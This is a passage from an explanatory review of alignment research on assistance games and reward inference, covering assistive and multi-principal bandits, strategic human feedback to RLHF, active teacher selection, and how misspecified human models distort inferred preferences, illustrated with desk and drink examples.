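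In the version where the robot moves first, it learned in training to start by pulling all the arms about equally, which gave the person a fair sample of each. It then let her choose and observed which arms she pulled. For the last rounds, it took over again and pulled the arm it estimated to be best. Robots trained for the noisy expert skipped the first stage, since an expert has nothing to learn from the samples.

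A similar plan would make sense for the desk. The robot could try several arrangements in the first week, let the owner arrange things herself in the second, and then keep to whatever she seems to have settled on. Nobody programmed this plan into the robots, but it depends on the game's assumption that payoffs stay fixed. If her tastes changed, a robot that had stopped observing her would keep acting on her old ones.

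### A person with a known bias

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) also includes biases in its simulation of a person learning by trial and error. She feels losses more strongly than gains and overestimates small probabilities. A robot that learned only from her choices would reproduce these biases, so the simulated robot also sees which kind of outcome each pull produces, though not its value to her, and has an exact description of her biases. It can then infer from her choices how much she values each outcome.

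The test was 300 games of 300 rounds each, with two arms. When the riskier arm was better, an unbiased learner earned 100.4, while the biased person earned 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the robot. The robot had a perfect description of her biases, but it made up only about an eighth of her shortfall, and the gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, her caution was an advantage, and the robot took away some of it. She earned 161.4 alone and 159.2 with the robot, a statistically significant drop.

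### Chan's second thoughts

Looking back in 2026, Chan still thinks the paper was right to allow for people who discover their preferences only by experience. He regards the lock-in theorem as its main result, because it shows that a robot that misreads a person's learning can prevent that learning. He also gives the paper some credit for using neural networks to find good robot strategies, which was less common at the time.

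Chan is more critical of the rest. He now finds it fairly obvious that an informative strategy can beat one that is better in isolation, and says the team included the information bound partly to prove its competence. His main worry is that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The project began as a general theory of people and robots learning a reward together. One conference rejected it in 2018, partly because most of the experiments used bandits anyway, so the team narrowed it to bandits and added theorems. These changes got the paper published, but Chan thinks the narrowing removed most of what made the original idea interesting.

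He would now replace most of the theorems and many of the experiments with a simple application to real human data, even in a toy setting. The table of mismatched robots supports this view, because it shows that whether a robot helps or harms depends heavily on how the person learns, and theorems about invented learners cannot show which of those learners real people resemble. The paper also gives designers little guidance on how to build a model of learning into a real system, because the networks found their strategies by trial and error.

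According to Chan, nobody in AI safety really built on the work. By 2022 the usual way to train AI systems on human preferences was much cruder. Developers fitted a model to people's judgements, then trained a neural network to score well on that model. This method doesn't involve a person acting alongside the machine or account for people's uncertainty about what they want. Chan thinks assistance games proved too hard to apply to large systems and were not very fruitful as theory either.

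Koller and colleagues, who work in robotics, extended the game directly, and others have studied similar problems. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies a player who offers incentives to another who is still estimating each arm's reward. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026), a person learns about the features of a decision by exploring, instead of learning the rewards of arms.

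### When the robot sees the reward and the person knows her wishes

Theoretical work on assistance games has also continued. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reverse the assistive bandit's division of knowledge in their 2026 learning algorithms:

| | Assistive bandit | Repeated assistance game of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | Only the rewards she has received | Her preference in every round |
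| What the robot sees | Her requests and its own pulls | Her action, its own action and the reward |
| Preferences | Fixed | Can change every round |
| Main difficulty | Helping her learn and report | Agreeing on what her actions mean |

Suppose she wants tea, coffee or water each morning, her choice varies from day to day, and she can tell the robot which only by switching on a red or a green light. The robot brings a drink, and both of them see whether it was the right one. If she wanted the same drink every day, the robot could ignore the lights and try drinks until one was right. Because her choice changes, they need a code, and a code with two lights has to leave out one of the three drinks.

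In their method, the robot becomes the bandit player. It treats each light as a separate bandit, with the drinks as its arms, and gives recent results enough weight to notice when a light's meaning has changed. The person calculates a good code for both of them from her past wishes, and changes it rarely so that the robot can keep up. This guarantees them 63% of the best fixed code's reward, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on.

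The shortfall per round shrinks slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the person and the robot agree beforehand on how a sequence of her actions encodes a new strategy, 100 times as many are enough. The guarantee also requires the person to run an algorithm at least as elaborate as the robot's.

It also assumes that nothing the pair do affects what she will want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. In the drinks example, the rarest wish comes up on at most a third of mornings, so some fixed code would be right at least two-thirds of the time. But for each light, the robot can bring at most one drink with a probability above one half. With only two lights, she has no more than an even chance of getting at least one of the three drinks. If each morning she wanted such a drink, the pair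 would fall short of the best fixed code by at least one-sixth of a point every morning, however long they continued.

That proof assumes the worst possible sequence of wishes, and a real person isn't trying to defeat her robot. But someone who is still discovering what she likes does react to what the robot brings her. She may never have wanted green tea until the robot brought some by mistake. The 2026 guarantee doesn't apply to her, and the assistive bandit applies only if her tastes were fixed all along.

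### Shoppers who don't know what to ask for

Assistants based on language models now face the same difficulty in conversation. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 needed help with at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

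The researchers then built a test with simulated shoppers, each of whom had one right item but began with only a few preferences. An assistant had five turns of conversation to help the shopper form more preferences, and then recommended five items. It succeeded if the shopper picked the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper discover them. In that harder condition, none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in clothing, films or books. Stronger models have since replaced these five, so the scores are out of date, but the way they failed is informative. The tested models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained a technical feature. In bandit terms, they observed and exploited quickly but explored too little on the shopper's behalf.

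These shoppers are easier to help than Chan's learners. They become aware of a preference when the assistant mentions the right feature, without having to live with the product, and Saracay and colleagues assume that they never change their minds afterwards. When the researchers replaced the assistants' descriptions of the examples with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%, with no change to the model.

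## What changes when the robot serves or consults several people?

A person who shares the same reward as a robot gains nothing by misleading it about what she likes. But when a robot serves two people who disagree, it has to balance their interests, for example by maximising the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so either may do better by pretending to want something else.

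*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several principals, the people on whose behalf the robot acts. Each principal knows their own reward function, and the robot has to infer everyone's from what they do.

### How exaggeration pays

Suppose the owner of the desk now shares it with a colleague. They can keep the papers in a tray, in a drawer or in a pile, and each arrangement is worth this much per day:

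| | Tray | Drawer | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Colleague | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The values come from Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), a follow-up paper that is also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. If the robot asks the owner and her colleague for their values and both tell the truth, it picks the drawer and each gets 0.4. If the owner instead claims to value the tray at 1 and the rest at 0, the totals become 1 for the tray, 0.4 for the drawer and 0.6 for the pile, so the robot picks the tray. She gets 0.6 and her colleague gets nothing. If he exaggerates too, the tray and the pile tie, and a coin toss gives each of them 0.3 on average. Each does better by exaggerating whether or not the other does, but both get more when both are honest than when both exaggerate.

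A cleverer rule cannot remove the temptation in general. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard studied procedures that turn several people's actions into one outcome, when people may have any preferences. He proved that if everyone always has a best way to act, whatever the others do, then either one person decides alone or only two outcomes are possible. Adding chance helps only a little. The robot could toss a coin and give the winner their favourite arrangement. Neither person would then have a reason to lie, but the robot would never choose the drawer.

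Fickinger and colleagues tested whether working out a good lie might be too hard for people to bother. They simulated two people who each walked a route through a small grid, while a robot inferred one reward function from both routes. Their program quickly found the best route for one person to show the robot, which was the honest route when the other person had similar tastes and a misleading one when their tastes were very different.

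### When pretending costs too much

In the bandit version, people first pull arms and keep the rewards, without stating their values. The robot sees the pulls but not the rewards, and then pulls an arm for everyone. Unlike the learners in the one-person assistive bandit, these people already know what each arm is worth to them, so anyone who makes a misleading pull gives up some reward.

Suppose the owner and her colleague each have the desk to themselves for some days. The robot then keeps one arrangement for 10 days. It counts each person's most frequent arrangement as a vote and breaks ties in the order drawer, pile, tray. If both are honest, the owner votes for the tray and her colleague for the pile. The pile wins the tie, and the owner gets nothing from those 10 days. If she pretends to prefer the drawer, the drawer wins and she gets 4. But each day of pretending lowers her total by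 0.2, and she has to pretend on more than half of her days.

| Days each has alone | Days she must pretend | Cost to her | Gain to her | Does pretending pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 4 | Yes |
| 21 | 11 | 2.2 | 4 | Yes |
| 39 | 20 | 4.0 | 4 | No difference |
| 59 | 30 | 6.0 | 4 | No |

From 40 days on, she does best by being honest. By then she earns 24 from her own days and at most 6 from the robot's.

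Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a person gives up at least Δ with each insincere pull, and nothing the robot does afterwards can be worth more than R to her. If a share s of her T pulls are insincere, she loses at least sTΔ and gains at most R, so pretending cannot pay when

T > R / (sΔ).

At the desk, R is 6, Δ is 0.2 and s is at least one half, so more than 60 days are enough under any rule the robot uses. Under the voting rule, 40 days are enough because pretending wins her only 4. The follow-up paper calls an arrangement "collegial" when people earn enough of the reward through their own work to keep them honest.

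People also have less reason to vote dishonestly when the group's outcome is a smaller part of what they stand to gain. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's values adding up to 1. If the other two vote for one person's second and third choices, her honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. When her vote has no other effect, she gains by voting dishonestly if her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values. Fickinger and colleagues show that this share falls to a ninth if she also receives the option she votes for, and it counts as much to her as the group's outcome.

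### Honest choices can hide the compromise

Honesty has a price at the desk. When the owner pretends to prefer the drawer, the two of them earn 0.8 per day from the robot's choice, and when she is honest they earn 0.6. Their honest pulls show the robot two favourites but not the compromise between them. (Pretending can also do harm. If the colleague valued the tray at 0.1, the drawer at 0 and the pile at 0.9, the same pretence would cut the total from 0.9 to 0.4.)

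This makes it harder to serve several people than one, even if nobody lies. A robot that has watched one perfectly rational person choose can then pull her best arm forever. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with several people, a robot that watches and then commits to an arm can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

They also propose a way to learn people's second choices. The robot lets people choose in turn, but carries out a choice only if that person has not made it before. People prefer to have good things sooner, so they work down their lists from best to worst. An arm gets one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third. Half the time, the robot then picks an arm with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. With M arms, the best possible total is at most a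 constant times √(M log M) times the average total this method achieves.

That guarantee limits how bad the outcome can be, but it doesn't make the robot good at finding compromises. At the desk, the method picks the drawer only 30% of the time and earns 0.66 on average, slightly less than it would earn by choosing an arrangement at random.

All these results come from proofs and simulations, with no human data. They assume that people know their own values exactly, care only about their own rewards and can work out what the robot will infer from their choices.

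### Do people try to steer what machines learn?

There is good evidence that people act strategically towards algorithms that learn from them, though not always for selfish reasons. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Those who were told that its algorithm mainly learned from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told it mainly learned from listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they steered algorithms in everyday life, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be flooded with it. But each participant was shaping their own recommendations, which is closer to teaching one's own robot than to competing with someone else for influence over a shared one.

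Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Across five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, those who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often, even though it cost them money. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, they kept doing so after learning that the training was over.

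In three later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that the AI would later respond to proposals they made. A calculating player would have accepted unfair offers, both to take the money now and to train the AI to accept unfair offers from them later, but participants rejected them. The researchers think intuition explains this better than calculation.

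This result is a problem for the collegial solution, which relies on people being unwilling to give up some of their own payoff to give a misleading demonstration. These participants paid to change what the machine learned, apparently not for their own profit. The sums were only a few dollars, though, and people might be less willing to give up larger ones.

### Newer rules for pooling feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train AI systems on many people's comparisons of answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that one strategic person can make the result of an existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. They also use Gibbard's argument to show that if k people give feedback, any method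 that makes honesty everyone's best policy achieves at most 1/k of the best total in the worst case.

Their alternative estimates each person's weight for each feature and takes the median. If three people report weights of 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5. If the third person reports 100 instead, the average jumps from 5.3 to 35.7, but the median stays at 5. The method makes honest reporting nearly optimal, and it approaches the best total as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. This holds only if the machine can vary each feature independently. The desk example does not meet this condition, because choosing the tray rules out the drawer and the pile. The results are purely theoretical.

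In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) get around Gibbard's theorem by holding a separate vote between two options on every question the machine has to answer. With only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. This works when each person's total reward is the sum of their rewards from the individual questions. Picking a person at random for each question and following their preference also gives nobody a reason to misreport what they prefer.

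Votes leave out how strongly people feel, so picking people at random can do arbitrarily badly when a few care intensely about something that most mildly oppose. To see how often this matters, Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Picking people at random lost only a limited share of the best total in all four. But it would have left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers worse off than if the machine had answered at random, as would ordinary RLHF and maximising the total. The researchers assumed the choices were honest and did not test whether people would lie.

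### Choosing whom to ask

People who want the same thing can also disagree, because some of them make more mistakes. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers usually treat feedback as if it came from one person, even in projects where annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. In the paper's hidden-utility bandit, several teachers share one reward function, so none of them has a reason to mislead the robot. The teachers differ in how noisy their answers are and how much it costs to ask them.

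Each arm produces items with fixed probabilities. At every step, the robot either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees the item and earns the item's value, but doesn't see what that value is. If it asks a teacher, it learns which of two randomly chosen items that teacher prefers, and pays the fee.

In the main example, the robot recommends conferences to a student, and the items are types of paper:

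| | Applications (worth 8) | Benchmarks (worth 5) | Theory (worth 1) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

The robot can consult three professors. One answers at random, one has a noise level of 100, and one has a noise level of 0.02 and is almost never wrong. They charge nothing, but each question takes a day that the student could have spent reading a paper.

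The robot needs to know how much each of the three types is worth, as well as their order. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, they would still be the best type, but ICML would beat ICLR by 5.2 to 5.0. An almost perfect teacher prefers applications to benchmarks every time, whether the gap is 3 or 1. A teacher with a noise level of 2 would prefer them 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% if it is 1, so a few dozen answers would show the robot which gap is right. Freedman and colleagues conclude that a less reliable teacher is sometimes the better one to ask. But their own noisy professor, with a noise level of 100, is too noisy for this. The percentages would be 50.7 and 50.2, and telling them apart would take about 40,000 answers.

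The active teacher selection algorithm keeps a belief about the items' values and about what each arm produces. Before each step, it simulates many possible sequences of pulls and questions, and estimates the reward if the robot then kept pulling the arm that looked best. It takes the step with the highest estimate and updates its belief. It can therefore stop asking questions when another answer is unlikely to change its choice, and resume later.

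Freedman and colleagues compared active teacher selection with a naive robot that explores at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimates the values once and then always pulls the arm that looks best. This resembles ordinary RLHF, where developers collect the feedback first and train afterwards. Other baselines acted at random, pulled arms at random, or planned when to ask but could not choose the teacher. Each algorithm ran 25 times for 1,000 steps on each of 20 versions of the conference problem. Active teacher selection learned the values most accurately and earned the most reward when later rewards counted for less. The naive robots with longer exploration found the best conference about as often as active teacher selection did, but earned less. The planner that could not choose its teacher usually failed to find the best conference.

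Part of the planner's lead over the naive robots may come from its access to a better professor. The naive robots learned values only from the professor with a noise level of 100, who prefers a paper worth 8 to one worth 1 just 51.7% of the time.

In a second application, the arms are two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, the items are symptoms, and the "teachers" are a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a laboratory test costing $62. Active teacher selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. But a baseline that assigned the three options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward. Freedman and colleagues correctly reply that this baseline never learns which vaccine is best, a central aim of a trial, but the reward they gave the algorithm does not include that aim.

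The prices and test accuracies came from published data, but the patients and professors were simulated. The method also assumes that the robot knows how noisy each teacher is, or can estimate it by giving them all the same comparison. If the teachers were the owner of the desk and her colleague, a robot that assumed they shared the same values would wrongly conclude from his preference for the pile that he was unreliable. Freedman and colleagues warn that such biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely.

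A teacher may also be reliable on one subject but not another. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore gives each teacher a separate reliability for each type of question, and chooses the question and the teacher together. Many models still assume a teacher is equally expert in every context, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

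## How much do choices reveal when the model of the chooser is wrong?

The robots in these games usually assume that a person is noisily rational. They have to assume something about how her preferences lead to her behaviour, because the same choices could be sensible given one set of preferences and foolish given another.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Suppose the owner of the desk always puts her papers in the tray and never in a pile. At least three explanations fit:

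| What she values | How she chooses | Where the robot should put the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tray 1, pile 0 | She takes the better option | In the tray |
| Tray 0, pile 1 | She takes the worse option | In a pile |
| Both 0 | She follows a habit | Either place |

All three predict the same choice every day, so watching her for longer will not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

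The noisily rational formula has the same ambiguity. It depends only on value divided by β, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. If the tray is worth 3 and the pile 1, a person with β = 1 chooses the tray 88% of the time. A person with β = −1 who values them at −3 and −1 also chooses the tray 88% of the time, because she likes the pile better but tends to choose what she likes less. Only the assumption that β is never negative rules out the second case.

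When a robot doesn't know how a person's choices relate to what she wants, watching her in many different situations may not resolve the ambiguity, though it does reduce other kinds of ambiguity if she is perfectly rational. Asking her doesn't remove it either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume something about how her answers relate to what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't reveal what she values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. "She values whatever she does, and does what she values" needs a program little longer than one that describes her behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the true explanation, so that she wants the opposite of what she really wants and chooses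 what she wants least, gives an explanation about as short as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to state how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

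People do manage to understand one another, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Assuming that people mostly choose what they want is enough to dismiss the second row of the table, but everyday cases are harder. If the owner leaves her papers in a pile every evening, she may like the pile, or she may be too tired to file them. The robot should leave the papers alone in the first case and file them in the second.

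### How far a wrong model can mislead

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when a robot has the wrong model of a person, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be hers. The robot therefore gets no warning that its model is wrong. Researchers disagree about how far the inferred reward function is likely to be from hers.

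Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case a tiny error in the model of the human causes a huge error in the inferred reward. In a version of their example, a robot tries to infer whether the owner of a desk lamp, with a brightness from 0 to 1, likes the light dim or bright. It assumes that she is noisily rational. She likes it dim, but people who like it dim are also drawn to a sliver of settings around 0.9. If the sliver covers a trillionth of the range and the quirk makes those settings a billion times more likely, she chooses one of them less than once in a thousand times, so the robot's model of her is almost perfect. But if the only setting it observes is in the sliver, it infers that she likes the light bright.

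This bias has to fall exactly on the data that the robot happens to see, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also prove a more hopeful result. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the robot's model and the person's real behaviour, and c measures how sharply her choices single out one reward function. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the error. Roughly, the condition requires that if an action becomes less attractive as some part of the reward rises, a further rise never makes it more attractive again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy it, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that does not.

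They tested this in small grid worlds and in a computer game about landing a spacecraft. Their simulated people overestimated their control over events, were short-sighted or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the robot's model of the person produced only small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 real people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the landing pad's location from the program's flying. Its estimate improved as the researchers changed its model of the pilot from near-perfect flying towards the way these people flew.

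Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. A reward function that values the tray at 0.01 and the pile at 0 is numerically close to one with those values swapped, but the two rank the tray and the pile in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead compare how reward functions rank whole courses of action, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. If the robot is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

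Suppose that a reward function gives a reward of 950 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. A person who values outcomes one step away at 95% of immediate ones counts the penalty as 950, so it cancels the reward, and she behaves as if neither existed. A person who values them at 94% counts the penalty as 940, so each visit is worth 10 to her. A robot that confuses these two people can infer that someone likes kitchens when she doesn't, or fail to notice that she does. Larger rewards and penalties make the distortion larger, however close the two discount rates are.

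The same holds for small errors about how actions change the world. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that a wrong noise level, by contrast, leaves the ranking intact. That is enough for a robot that only has to pick the best action, but the robot in the off-switch game needs to know how often the person errs before it can decide whether to wait for her.

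These theorems are compatible with Hong and colleagues' experiments, some of which also gave the robot a wrong discount rate. In those grid worlds the robot had to infer only one number, the value of reaching the goal, so it could not wrongly infer a reward for visiting kitchens. The robot in Skalse and Abate's theorems considers every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, provided the person's true one is not ruled out too. A designer who rules out too many runs into the same problem as the coffee robot that tracked only strength.

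The discounting result also applies only where actions affect what happens next. In a bandit or the obey-or-disobey game they don't, so assuming the wrong discount rate does no harm there, but other errors about the person still do.

### Correcting for a known bias

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming noisy rationality led a robot to very poor inferences about simulated people with other biases, both in random decision problems and in a driving task. But in many cases a robot that knew the type of bias did much better, even when it had the strength wrong. A robot that modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

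In Koller and colleagues' risk-averse bandit, the robot knows the person's bias exactly and can correct for it. The simulated person feels a gain as its square root and a loss as twice its square root. Suppose a gamble wins 100 or loses 16 with equal probability, for an average of 42. Leaving aside her distortion of probabilities, it feels to her like 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. A certain gain of 4 feels like 2, so she takes the 4. A robot that assumed she chose the option with the higher average value would conclude that the gamble was worth less than 4. Koller and colleagues' robot instead looks for felt values that explain all her choices so far, then reverses the distortion to get the real values.

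Even with this exact correction, the robot helped her only slightly when the riskier arm was better. It harmed her when the safer arm was better, because in that case the bias had helped her outscore the unbiased learner.

### What a learner's exploration reveals

An expert who always pulls the best arm shows the robot only which arm is best. A learner can show more, because how long she takes to give up on an arm may depend on how bad it is. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) uses this delay to estimate the arms' values in the inverse bandit problem, where the robot sees her pulls but not her rewards.

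Suppose she tries each remaining arm in turn and drops one when its average falls behind the leader's by

2√(2 ln T / n),

where T is the total number of pulls she plans and n is how often she has tried each arm. With T = 10,000, she drops an arm after 500 tries if it trails by about 0.38, and after 2,000 tries if it trails by about 0.19. A robot that knows her rule can therefore estimate the gap from the moment she drops the arm.

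If she tries a bad arm n times on average, no method of making such estimates can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n), or below 1/16 if n is less than 1. Halving this minimum takes four times as many tries. But a good learner's tries of a bad arm grow only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. If she plays a million rounds instead of a thousand, she tries each bad arm about twice as many times, which lowers the minimum error by only 29%. To teach the robot faster, she would have to keep pulling arms she already believes are bad.

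Guo and colleagues give estimation methods that match this limit for two families of learner, including the one above. The robot has to know which algorithm the learner uses. It also has to know the best arm's average reward, or it can learn only the differences between the arms' average rewards. Assuming this knowledge is reasonable when the learner is a program running laboratory experiments, which is one of their applications, but much less reasonable when the learner is a person. Chan's robots often did harm when they assumed the wrong way of learning.

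The choices of some good learners also reveal almost nothing. Suppose a person tries all the arms at random for a fixed period, then pulls the one with the best average for the rest of the game. Her regret per round shrinks towards zero as games get longer, but she spends just as long on a terrible arm as on one that is nearly the best.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what a robot can learn if it knows only that a person's regret per round shrinks in this way. It can do well by assuming at every step that her latest choice was the best one, but it cannot in general learn how much better that choice is than the others. It can learn this if she is noisily rational, her estimates approach the true values, and the robot knows her noise level. Such a learner never stops making mistakes, and the robot can work out how much worse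 an option is from how rarely she chooses it. For example, if β = 1 and she settles into choosing the tray 88% of the time and the pile 12%, the tray must be worth ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, more to her than the pile.

### Recovering beliefs instead of values

While a person is still learning, she acts on her beliefs about the arms. If she had bad luck with a good arm, her choices will reflect her low opinion of it. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to recover her beliefs rather than the arms' true values.

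They study learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each arm seems and how uncertain they are about it. In one version, the probability of pulling an arm is

Φ((μ − κ)/σ),

where μ is her estimate of the arm's value, σ is her uncertainty about it, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Her uncertainty depends on what she knew at the start, how noisy the rewards are and how often she has pulled each arm. A robot that knows the first two can count the pulls, calculate σ, and run the formula backwards to find the gaps between her estimates.

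Suppose there are two arms, her uncertainty about each is 0.2, and she pulls the first 90% of the time. Her estimates for the two arms must then differ by 0.51. If the robot's figure of 90% is off by up to half a percentage point, it will infer a gap between 0.50 and 0.52. If she pulls the first arm 99% of the time, the gap is 0.93, but the same error gives a range of 0.87 to 1.03. As she settles on one arm, very different beliefs produce almost identical behaviour, so small errors in the measured frequency cause large errors in the inferred gap.

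Petriconi and colleagues respond by using only rounds in which she pulls an arm other than her usual one and both arms had a reasonable chance. A stricter threshold makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds, and hardly any rounds qualify once she has settled on an arm.

Unlike Guo and colleagues' robot, theirs does not need to know her exact algorithm, but her way of learning has to resemble the family they assume. The robot also needs good estimates of her probabilities, and a single pull provides little information about them. In one set of simulations, the learner kept its probabilities fixed for 500 to 2,000 pulls at a time so that the robot could estimate them by counting, but few people would repeat a task like arranging a desk that many times before learning from it.

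### When the person may be teaching

So far the person has behaved as if nobody were watching. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a robot that assumes this puts a ceiling on what it can infer. Suppose k moves are equally good for the shape she wants, and m moves, including those k, are equally good for the other shape. When she makes one of the k moves, the robot's belief in the right shape rises from b to

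mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

In the example, k is 1 because only a block at the side fits the first shape, and m is 2 because a block at the side or on top fits the second. If she wants the first shape and the robot initially gives that a probability of 0.3, placing a block at the side raises the probability only to 0.6/1.3 = 0.46, so the robot still builds the second shape. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes someone who never errs.

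A robot that expects to be taught is not limited by the ceiling. It works out what she would do if she expected a literal robot, meaning one that takes her moves at face value. If she wanted the second shape, she would put her block on top, since that move can only mean the second shape. A block at the side would leave a literal robot in more doubt, and it might respond with the wrong block. She has a reason to use the side only if she wants the first shape, so when the robot sees a block there, its belief in the first shape approaches 100% as her mistakes become rarer.

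This reasoning requires her to imagine a literal robot that is a little noisy. If that robot always acted on the more probable shape, it would complete the second shape after either move, and someone who wanted that shape would have no reason to avoid the side. Her own choices must also be fairly careful. If the imagined robot's noise level is 1, the belief rises from 0.3 to 0.93 under the formulas of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac when her noise level is 0.2, and to 0.66 when it is 0.5. When her noise level is also 1, the belief reaches only 0.49, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

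Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already warned against relying on people to teach. They prove that a literal robot with a teaching person always does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a literal person. Because a teaching person chooses her moves to suit a literal robot, she does at least as well with that robot as a literal person would. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better with a literal person.

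They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had walked through a grid in which some tile colours carried a points penalty. One group played only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also be paid for the learner's score. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the penalties at least as well as the other robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70.0% of these teachers fitted the teaching model better than the literal one, which explains part of the result. But in simulations with this mixture of people, the robot that expected teaching still did better, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

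A more accurate model of people might not fix this, because predicting behaviour and inferring preferences are different tasks. Milli and Dragan give an example with this structure. Of nine people, three like the tray and six like the pile. One tray-lover and two pile-lovers leave their papers on a chair, and the others put them where they like them. A robot that starts at even odds and uses a model with these frequencies learns nothing about someone's preference from seeing her use the chair. With a worse model, in which two-thirds of the pile-lovers use the chair, the robot would infer a 67% probability that she likes the pile, which happens to be right. The accurate model would do equally well if the robot knew from the start that twice as many people like the pile, but a robot often won't know that.

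Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what a person does, and so gives her more control, even if its model of her is wrong. Their own game shows that each side is partly right. The table gives the chance that the person and the robot build the shape she wants, assuming neither makes mistakes and the robot's initial belief matches how often people want each shape.

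| Robot | Person | 30% want the first shape | 10% want the first shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 70% | 90% |
| Literal | Teaching | 70% | 90% |
| Expects teaching | Literal | 65% | 55% |
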